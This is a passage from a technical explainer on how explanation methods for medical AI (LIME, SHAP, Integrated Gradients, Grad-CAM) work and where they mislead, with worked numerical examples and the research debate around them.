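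A diagnostic model returns a risk even for an impossible patient, but nothing in its training made that risk sensible, so the surrogate fits its coefficients partly to arbitrary outputs. Sampling only realistic patients avoids this but makes it harder to distinguish features that vary together. If haemoglobin and haematocrit always rise and fall together, no set of realistic copies can show which one the model uses, and a surrogate may well divide the weight between them. Independent sampling separates them. It also lets Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the standard software gives an unused feature a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

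Sampling noise is a simpler problem. LIME draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can differ. When Burger redrew only the samples, from the same pool of real records, the top-ranked feature changed in 8% of cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* gives this instability as a reason not to rely on LIME for high-stakes decisions, where reproducibility is a regulatory and ethical requirement. More samples help because the coefficients settle towards fixed values, and for patient records extra samples take little computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 copies and a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one image. A narrow width makes the coefficients harder to stabilise, since most copies then have almost no weight. Changing the weighting can also help. In *Improving LIME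 Stability via Density-Awareness*, Tzionis, Kougka and colleagues (2026) got more stable explanations by also taking into account how densely the samples cluster, though even a perfectly stable explanation can still have the wrong width.

People can also make explanations of this kind misleading on purpose.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin's 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* argues that medicine and criminal justice should mostly stop using such explanations. A surrogate that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it, and any other surrogate is wrong somewhere. Transparent models are often just as accurate as opaque ones, so Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use them.

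The opening step assumes that a surrogate that matches the model is also simple enough to read. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows that a surrogate can match closely without being simple. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote surrogates for 32 stroke models that it could only query. The surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976 but a median of 128 terms. An analyst's version with 42 terms reached an R² of 0.959. Replacing a neural network with a 128-term formula would make the arithmetic public, but a doctor could not easily read it at the bedside.

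An imperfect surrogate must be wrong somewhere, but a local explanation is only meant to hold near one patient. "Without the fever, this patient's risk would be 0.40" is an exact statement about the pneumonia model, although nobody could rebuild the model from it. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness usually requires a complete description of the model, and they ask only that the surrogate be right near the patient. Rudin replies that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. This is a strong reply to LIME as people commonly use it, because the chart shows neither the width nor the error for that patient, although a developer could display both.

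The evidence from patient records mostly supports Rudin on accuracy. Liu and Yang trained their models on 25 clinical variables from the International Stroke Trial and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. For both death and "death or dependency" at six months, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.794. So did an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate curves for its features and a few pairs of features. Gradient-boosted trees, a type of tree ensemble, reached 0.792, and neural networks reached 0.791 and 0.789. The logistic regression was more flexible than a basic one, as it allowed curved effects and included two combinations of variables that the researchers had chosen in advance. The results also come from a single trial, concern prognosis rather than diagnosis, and rely on variables that stroke doctors already thought worth recording.

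Rudin offers a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which statisticians call the Rashomon set. If this set is large, it probably contains a simple model. The argument doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists for any given disease, and Rudin accepts that finding one can be computationally hard.

There is some evidence the other way. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) extracted if-then rules from the internal representation of a neural network. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, these rules scored 0.985, but the score fell to 0.717 when the researchers translated them into ordinary patient features. The score is the average of sensitivity and specificity, although the paper calls it AUROC. The drop suggests that making rules readable can greatly reduce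 performance, although the dataset is small and the comparison is between single short rules, not whole models. It shows that a rule with two conditions can't capture everything in the network. A transparent model with ten or twenty terms might do much better.

Images are harder for Rudin's argument because a single pixel has no medical meaning, so a short list of pixel coefficients would explain nothing. Rudin proposes prototype networks, which learn typical parts of the training images, such as the head of a particular bird species, and classify a new image by adding up how closely its parts resemble them. The model actually uses these similarities to classify the image, and Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks on which the prototype versions were based. However, this evidence is from 2019, and the example is a picture of a sparrow rather than a medical image. The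 similarity scores also come from the layers of a deep network, so a radiologist could see that the model scored a patch as similar to a known tumour without knowing in what respect.

Doctors and patients can't learn everything they want to know from a transparent model, even one as accurate as an opaque model. The marker-minus-hydration model was transparent and still easy to misread. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) raise a different objection in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*. They imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months to see her grandchild born. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years recommends palliative care. Alice couldn't tell from its formula whether the recommendation fits what she values. This objection applies more to treatment advice than to diagnosis, and it gives no reason to prefer an opaque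 model.

Transparent models also take more expert time to build, which Rudin considers a minor drawback compared with the harm a flawed model can do. A hospital that has bought a commercial product often can't rebuild it. If the vendor provides only predictions, the product can be examined only by querying it. A long surrogate that no clinician would read may still help an auditor do this.

Rudin proposes two regulations. The stricter one would ban an opaque model from certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task. The milder rule is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that the transparent model will be better. It would also replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for each product.

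## Weights from Shapley values

LIME's weights depend on a neighbourhood width, and there is no agreed way to set it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which replaces the width with a rule from game theory. SHAP users must still choose what stands in for an absent feature. They also often read the weights as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed, which can be badly wrong.

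### Averaging over every order

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group earns when each member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in the total when they join. The rule then averages that credit over every possible order of joining. SHAP treats the patient's features as the members and the predicted risk as the earnings.

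The pneumonia model has two features and therefore two orders. For the patient with both findings, with "no fever, no shadow" as the reference input, the credits are:

| Order | Fever | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| fever first | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| shadow first | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The two averages add up to 0.80, the difference between this patient's risk of 0.90 and the reference risk of 0.10. Each finding gets half of the 0.40 that appears only when both are present.

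With more features, many orders involve the same step, so the formula groups them by the set S of features that have already joined:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the weight of feature i, M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, S is either empty or contains the other feature, and the fraction is ½ in both cases.

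Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions, which Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the weights add up to the whole amount to be divided.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute identically get the same weight.
- Dummy player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two smaller models' outputs, a feature's weight is the sum of its weights in the two.

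Biccari and colleagues also proved that, for a model that predicts several things at once, the only rule that meets all four conditions is to calculate a separate set of weights for each prediction. A model that outputs a risk for each of three diseases would therefore need three sets of weights.

Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of conditions. One is consistency, which means that a feature's weight must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee consistency, or even that the starting value and the weights add up to the prediction. With all four cases counted equally, LIME also gave fever 0.30 and the shadow 0.50, but its surrogate starts from 0 instead of 0.10, so it returns 0.80 for a patient whose predicted risk is 0.90.

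### How the software gets the numbers

Thirty features form over a billion sets, so the software can rarely try them all. The sampling version puts the features in random orders. For each order, it takes a randomly chosen training patient's record, replaces the values one at a time with those of the patient being diagnosed, and measures how much the output changes at each step.

Kernel SHAP fits a linear surrogate, as LIME does, but uses a fixed weighting that makes the coefficients Shapley values. Copies that keep almost none or almost all of the patient's features get the most weight, and the surrogate must match the model's output exactly for the patient and for the reference. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than the sampling version to reach similar accuracy.

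Tree SHAP, a later version for tree ensembles, is faster still. A decision tree has a limited number of end points, so the software can follow the branches and get exact values without trying every set of features. Because Shapley values are additive, it can then sum the results across the trees. For a linear model with independent features, the weight is just the coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the feature's average.

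The estimates can be rough. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's estimates with exact Shapley values on 3,200 cases from six decision trees with yes/no features. The software put all the features in the right order in only 113 cases (3.5%). The count doesn't show how far apart the misordered values were, so some may have been nearly tied. Still, a doctor shouldn't read much into one bar being slightly longer than the next.

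### What "absent" means

The formula requires the model's output when only some features are known, but most models can't run on a record with missing values. Whoever computes the weights has to choose values to fill in, because Shapley's four conditions don't determine them.

"No fever, no shadow" was one choice. The usual one is to fill the blanks from a sample of patients and average the outputs. Suppose half of all patients have a fever, half have a shadow, and the two are independent. The average risk is then 0.40, and all four kinds of patient get new weights:

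| Fever | Shadow | Predicted risk | Fever's weight | Shadow's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| yes | no | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.40 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| yes | yes | 0.90 | +0.20 | +0.30 |

For the patient with both findings, fever's weight drops from 0.30 to 0.20, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. The weights now add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk, rather than a healthy patient's risk. The patient with only a shadow has the average risk, so the two weights add up to zero.

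When features are correlated, there is a harder choice between two versions of SHAP. Marginal (or interventional) SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen patients, regardless of the known values. Conditional (or observational) SHAP uses only patients who share the known values. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

Suppose a model uses a patient's creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, and a second column in the record, which the model never uses, contains an exact copy. This patient's creatinine adds 4 to the output compared with the average patient. Under marginal SHAP, filling in the column the model uses raises the output by 4 and filling in the copy changes nothing, so the weights are 4 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, knowing either column's value determines the other's, so whichever column is filled in first gets the full 4 and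 the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each column a weight of 2, even though changing the copy would not affect the prediction.

The unread column can get weight without being an exact copy of creatinine. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives a formula for a linear model with two features. If their correlation is 0.5 and the patient is the same number of standard deviations above average on both, the unread column gets 1 and creatinine gets 3. This doesn't break the dummy-player condition, because the condition applies to v(S), and under conditional SHAP knowing the unread column's value changes v(S).

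Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way, then assumed that the features were independent to make the calculation easier, which produces marginal SHAP. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined the marginal way. Their reason is causal, since the question is what the model does with its inputs, and anyone can set those inputs directly. Typing a different number into the creatinine column is an intervention on the software that leaves the copy unchanged.

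Rozenfeld goes further and calls conditional SHAP unsound. With two features, it averages the weights from two causal assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first, but nobody would make both assumptions about a blood test and its duplicate.

The case for conditional SHAP is that it only averages over realistic patients. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on off-distribution inputs, as LIME's independent sampling does. Rozenfeld's example is a record with an age below 16 and a driving licence. The model has to extrapolate for such a record, and its output affects the weights. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) cites earlier work arguing that marginal weights can be incorrect for this reason when features are highly correlated. Rozenfeld accepts that this happens but considers it a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which developers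 can at least partly fix.

Marginal SHAP is better for checking which features a model uses. Conditional weights of 2 and 2 would lead an engineer to investigate a column that has no effect. Conditional weights are more useful for finding out which information in the record could substitute for the model's inputs, which is why Chen and colleagues' calculation could give BMI a weight in a model that had no BMI input. However, they are harder to estimate, because with thirty features there may be no other patient who shares all the known values.

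Neither version shows what would happen if the patient's body changed. Weight loss may lower blood pressure, so changing one input can change another. *Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third version that counts these effects and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its indirect effect. This version requires knowing what causes what.

### The same weight for a rising and a falling risk

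Consider a model with only one feature, age. SHAP assigns age the whole difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average. Suppose the predicted risk peaks at 60 and then falls. If a 70-year-old patient has a predicted risk of 0.50 and the average is 0.30, age gets a weight of +0.20. This patient's predicted risk would be lower at 75, but a doctor could easily take the positive weight to mean that the risk rises with age.

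Two other models show how little the weight reveals about the curve near the patient:

| Model | Risk at 65 | Risk at 70 | Risk at 75 | Average risk | Weight of age at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| peaks at 60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| rises throughout | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| falls near 70, very high risk in the young | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The first two models respond to ageing in opposite ways but give age the same weight. The first and third behave identically between ages 65 and 75, but their weights for age have different signs because the third gives younger patients a higher risk.

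A weight of zero can also mislead. If the risk in the first model has fallen to 0.30 by age 82, an 82-year-old patient gets a weight of exactly zero for age, even though the prediction is still changing with age.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem extends to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its weights add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over the reference inputs. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature gets the weight that its own curve would give it alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

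The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the patient's own, and some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. If the question is about ages 65 to 75, it is normally enough that some training patients are younger or older than that.
- The possible models are varied enough to combine any behaviour near the patient with a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are.

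A user may want to tell from the weights whether the risk rises or falls as the feature increases near the patient. Any rule for deciding this has some chance of recognising a rising model and some chance of recognising a falling one. The theorem shows that if each chance is measured on the model where the rule does worst, the two add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip already achieves.

As in the table, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that combines any chosen behaviour near the patient with any chosen weight. They do this by adjusting the model's output far from the patient until the average gives that weight. So for every model whose output rises with the feature near the patient, there is another with the same weight whose output falls. The same argument applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

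Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study in *Nature* in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to examine the eligibility criteria of cancer trials. Liu and colleagues treated values close to zero as a sign that a criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how much the treatment changes the risk of death. That inference isn't valid in general, though it may have been correct in this case.

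### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the weights mislead in ordinary models. It also doesn't apply to models known to be simple. In a linear model, a reader who knows the feature's average can recover its coefficient from the weight. The sign of the weight alone doesn't give the sign of the coefficient. If the predicted risk rises by 0.01 per year of age and the average patient is 60, a 40-year-old gets a weight of −0.20 for age.

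Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence about more typical cases. One is a calculation for a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, in which the sign of the weight disagreed with the direction of the curve for between a quarter and a half of the curves.

The other is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. The experiments used ten neural networks trained on each dataset and 20 examples from it, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding the features the output was most sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images,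 every method was close to guessing.

These experiments suggest that the problem the theorem describes also occurs in ordinary models. But none of the datasets was diagnostic (the tabular ones included wine, chess and the age of abalone), and the image tests used single pixels, whereas a radiologist looks at regions. SHAP's defenders can also say that it was never meant to answer this question. The +0.20 correctly measures how far the patient's risk is above average, and it is a mistake to read it as a slope.

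Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to learn about the model and then querying it directly. To learn how the prediction depends on age, a developer can run the model with the patient's age set to 65, 68, 72 and 75. The paper gives a formula for how many queries are enough to detect whether the output responds to a feature. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature, and a developer wants to know whether a change of up to 5% in the feature can move the output by 1%. For one feature, five random queries would detect this 92% of the time, without false alarms. For ten features that change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detecting it over 90% of the time takes about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

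Direct queries therefore take little computation for a single laboratory value but much more for a large group of features. Like marginal SHAP, they can also produce a combination of values that no real patient could have, because they change one value and hold the rest fixed.

### Explanation Cards

A single weight tells us only so much, so researchers often plot many. A SHAP dependence plot for age shows one dot per patient, with age on the horizontal axis and its SHAP weight on the vertical axis. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that these plots can also mislead.

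Günther and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts chronic heart disease. A 43-year-old patient has a weight of −0.22 for age, and most patients of about that age have weights between −0.3 and −0.1. At 53 the weight is about zero. This increase does not necessarily mean that the 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher ten years later. When the researchers took a patient whose 50 most similar patients showed the same upward pattern, and changed only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell.

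This can happen because changing one feature also changes the weights of the others. It happens on a small scale in the pneumonia model. In the table with the average patient as reference, giving a fever to a patient with neither finding raises fever's weight by 0.20, from −0.10 to +0.10. The predicted risk rises by only 0.10, because the shadow's weight falls from −0.20 to −0.30. A plot of fever's weights would show the rise of 0.20 but not the fall in the shadow's weight. The same may happen with exercise-induced angina in the heart model. Its weight varied from 0.3 to 0.5 among similar patients who all had it, so the weight depended on something else, possibly age.

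As a remedy, Günther and colleagues propose an Explanation Card, which the model's provider would supply with each explanation. The card for SHAP describes a group of similar patients, in their example the 50 nearest, and plots the weights within that group, with a line fitted to them and a pair of dotted lines around it. To draw the dotted lines, the software changes the age of every patient in the group, runs the model again, and records the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If the dotted lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as a description of how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning against reading it that way.

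The plot is exact for an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, because each weight then depends only on its own feature. Günther and colleagues proved that if each feature's weight barely depends on the other features within a group of patients, an additive model can closely approximate the real one for that group.

Cards would be a clear improvement on a bare bar chart. The authors suggest that they could also help providers meet the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act, which apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. But the software gets the dotted lines by querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. It could then simply show the doctor how this patient's prediction changes with age, and it isn't obvious what the SHAP weights add.

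### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva instead criticise SHAP on the basis of sufficiency, the sense of "use" in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. They argue that irrelevant features should get a weight of zero and relevant features a nonzero weight. SHAP can violate both requirements, even with exact Shapley values.

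Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with just two features. With the numbers rescaled to look like risks of infection, it could be this model:

| Immune suppression | High white-cell count | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.20 |
| no | yes | 0.60 |
| yes | no | 0.50 |
| yes | yes | 0.50 |

The model returns 0.50 for every patient with a suppressed immune system, whatever their white-cell count. For a patient with both features, immune suppression is relevant because it alone guarantees the 0.50, and the white-cell count is irrelevant.

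If all four combinations are equally common, the average risk is 0.45. Learning about immune suppression first moves the expected risk from 0.45 to 0.50, a change of +0.05. Learning about it second moves the expected risk from 0.55 to 0.50, a change of −0.05. SHAP averages these two changes and gives immune suppression a weight of zero. The white-cell count gets all the credit, +0.05, although changing it would not change this patient's prediction.

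The example assumes that every combination is equally common, as the group's proofs and examples generally do. This assumption is unrealistic, but the ranking does not require it. If 10% of patients have immune suppression and 20% independently have a high count, the weights are about +0.05 and +0.14, and the irrelevant feature still ranks first.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that models with these faults exist for any number of features above two or three, so the faults are not limited to small examples. The paper adds that Shapley's conditions are only rules for dividing credit, and that nobody has proved that the resulting values capture any particular property of an explanation. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) names medical diagnosis as one of the areas where this matters, because people who rely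 on the rankings could look at the wrong features.

The 2025 paper keeps Shapley's formula but changes the value function v. In the corrected version, v(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. Irrelevant features then always get a weight of 0. In the infection model, immune suppression gets a weight of 1 and the white-cell count gets 0.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets. They measured the overlap between the two feature rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a simple dataset of iris flowers, but 0.20 on SPECTF, a dataset of heart scans, and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that SHAP was misleading in almost all of their tests.

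That conclusion depends on accepting sufficiency as the standard. A low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but it doesn't show which one a doctor needs. The corrected scores in these tests were also approximate, because the software checked for guarantees only within a sample of records. A rare value can appear to guarantee the model's output because no other record in the sample shares it.

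The corrected scores can miss useful information, as in the pneumonia model. With a treatment cut-off of 0.30, the shadow scores 1 and fever scores 0 for the patient with both findings. But fever more than doubles this patient's risk, which a doctor deciding how urgently to act would want to know. SHAP's weight of 0.30 for fever reflects this increase. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* is careful on this point in places, describing the fault as one that concerns "rule-based explanations".

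The infection model is a harder case for SHAP's defenders. Critics don't need to appeal to sufficiency here, because no change to the white-cell count would alter this patient's prediction. The count's weight of +0.05 comes from patients without immune suppression, just as the +0.20 for age came partly from patients far from 70. Defenders can say that the weight correctly describes an average over patients whose immune status is unknown. But this patient's immune status is known, and a doctor reading the chart would reasonably assume that the software had taken it into account.

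The same group has since accepted that an all-or-nothing test of sufficiency is too coarse, because two sets of features may both fail to guarantee a prediction even though one comes much closer than the other. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) therefore consider the smallest changes to a patient's values that would flip the prediction. They credit each feature for the number of those changes that would be ruled out if its value were held fixed. They proved that software can compute these scores efficiently for decision trees. For other models, the software may first have to find every minimal set of features that could flip the prediction, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially.

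## Heatmaps over medical images

A chest film of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 features. Even with the pixels grouped into patches, LIME has to run the model on a thousand or more altered copies of the film. For a neural network, it is faster to use the training software, which can calculate in one backward pass how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The most common heatmap methods build on that calculation.

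### The plain gradient

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the network's score for a disease, which it converts into a probability in its last step, changes as only that pixel gets brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned these gradients into a heatmap. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's coefficient measures its importance. A linear formula approximates a deep network for images very close to a given one, and the gradients are that formula's coefficients. The formula resembles a LIME surrogate with an extremely narrow neighbourhood.

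Simonyan and colleagues plot the absolute value of each gradient, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

A more serious problem is that the gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose a network's score equals the brightness of one patch of lung up to 1 and stays at 1 for anything brighter. If a patient's patch has a brightness of 2, a small change in brightness doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the heatmap leaves the patch blank, even though the patch is the only reason the score is 1 rather than 0.

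### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a reference image, fades it gradually into the patient's image, and collects the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the patient's image, x′ is the reference image, F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 to 1 as the reference fades into the patient's image. The integral is the average gradient of pixel i during the fade. For the lung patch, with black as the reference, brightness goes from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in brightness, 2, gives a weight of 1, which is the full rise in the score.

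If the integral is computed exactly, the weights add up to the difference between the network's output for the patient's image and its output for the reference. In practice the software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it doesn't match that difference.

SHAP's weights also add up in this way, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. For example, if the output is the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective. Like a SHAP weight, the lung patch's weight of 1 doesn't show whether a slightly brighter patch would raise the score. The plain gradient,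 which is zero here, does show this. Bilodeau and colleagues, who are otherwise pessimistic about feature weights, make an exception for such tiny changes.

The reference image causes a separate problem in medicine. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the reference, so a pixel that has the same colour as the reference gets zero, however the network uses it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this is true of any single-colour reference. Black is the usual choice, but *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for skin cancer because melanomas are dark, so the lesion would get almost no weight. On a chest film, a black reference would tend to hide a pneumothorax (air that has leaked around a lung) because the air also appears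 dark.

One remedy is to average the weights over many real reference images, so that no colour always gets a weight of zero. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) instead proposes a counterfactual reference, a realistic image that closely resembles the patient's but lacks the evidence of disease. This makes better medical sense than a black image, which doesn't show a healthy person even if the model gives it a score near zero. However, the weights then also depend on the software that generated the counterfactual.

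### Grad-CAM step by step

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works on a late stage of the network instead of on the pixels. It was designed for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a channel, a coarse grid of numbers that shows how strongly a learned visual pattern is present at each position. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026), the convolutional network turns a 320-pixel chest film into 1,024 channels of 10 by 10 positions.

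Grad-CAM then goes through these steps:

1. It runs the network on the image and keeps the channels of the last convolutional layer.
2. It calculates the gradient of the disease score with respect to every number in every channel.
3. It averages the gradients within each channel, which gives one weight per channel.
4. It multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the channels together, position by position.
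5. It sets negative totals to zero.
6. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colours it.

In symbols, with Aₖ(p) for the value of channel k at position p, z for the score and N for the number of positions:

αₖ = (1/N) × Σₚ ∂z/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(p))

Each cell in a 10 by 10 grid covers a tenth of the film's width, which is a few centimetres of the patient. A small nodule takes up a fraction of one cell. The software usually smooths the grid when enlarging it, so the rounded edge of a red patch comes from the smoothing and doesn't trace the edge of a lesion.

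### Why the map adds up to the score

Many convolutional networks end in the same simple way. They average each channel over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and a linear layer then multiplies each average by a weight wₖ, adds the results, and adds a constant b, the bias:

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) × Σₚ Aₖ(p)

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same weights to draw a class activation map, the forerunner of Grad-CAM:

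M(p) = Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(p)

Adding up the map over all positions gives Σₖ wₖ × Σₚ Aₖ(p). This is the sum in the formula for the score, except that the formula divides it by N. Therefore:

Σₚ M(p) = N × (z − b)

A network with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid shows this in numbers. Channel one has a weight of 1 and channel two has a weight of 0.5:

| Position | Channel one | Channel two | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
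| top left | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| top right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| average | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The score minus its bias is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The map's values add up to 6, which is 4 positions times 1.5.

Grad-CAM gives the same picture for such a network. Raising any number in channel one by 1 raises both the channel's average and the score by 0.25, so the gradient is 0.25 everywhere in that channel. In channel two it is 0.125. Grad-CAM's map therefore has values of 1 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 2, but the colours look identical. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the match on eight real films. After they allowed for the factor N, the two calculations differed by less than 0.00002, against a peak of about 31.

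A heatmap is made up of the same numbers the network used to calculate the risk, so a bright red patch next to a predicted risk of 90% is not a second piece of evidence, though a radiologist may treat it as one. Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence in the score, not an independent measurement. The map does add information about location, since the same score could come from one corner of the image or from all four. Whether knowing the location helps to catch wrong diagnoses is an empirical question.

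The identity holds for the full map, but Grad-CAM displays only the positive part. Suppose a third channel has a weight of −1 and a single 3 in the top right. The full map is then 4, −3, 0 and 2, which adds up to 3, and the score minus its bias falls from 1.5 to 0.75, but Grad-CAM's picture does not change. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because they probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well when the negatives were kept. Discarding them makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but on a chest film the discarded region may be why the network classified the patient as probably healthy, and a doctor might want to see it.

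Software also usually rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. A map with values of 4 and 2 then looks the same as one with values of 0.4 and 0.2, so the brightness of the red doesn't show how strong the evidence was.

### Networks that weight positions differently

With average pooling, each value in the map, divided by the number of positions, is exactly what that position contributes to the score. Setting both channels to zero in the top-left position would lower the score by 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The map is faithful in this narrow sense, but it describes the last layer's grid, where each number can depend on pixels well outside its own square of the film.

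The claim also relies on the network treating all positions alike. Suppose a single 2×2 channel has a 4 in the top-left and bottom-right corners, and the final layer uses only the top-left value. The gradient is 1 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages these to 0.25 and applies the average to the whole channel, so both corners look equally bright, although the bottom-right corner has no effect on the score.

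This happens in trained networks too. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of its images and still found positive scores there.

HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each number by its own gradient. In the example, it gives 4 to the top left and 0 to the bottom right. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM's maps reflect the locations used by any convolutional network that ends in a single fully connected layer. Grad-CAM lacks this guarantee. Draelos and Carin (2021), in *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes*, extended the proof to a network that scores each slice of a CT scan and averages the scores. For networks that end in average pooling and one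 linear layer, including the widely used DenseNet and ResNet families, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer, so the criticism of Grad-CAM's locations doesn't apply there.

### What the network detected at the lit spot

Red over an enlarged heart doesn't show which property of the heart mattered, because the map adds the weighted channels into one number at each location. The 4 in the top left came from one channel with a weight of 1. Two other channels with values of 2 and 4 and weights of 1 and 0.5 would also have produced a 4, even if they responded to different patterns. Listing the channels separately wouldn't help much, because they have no labels.

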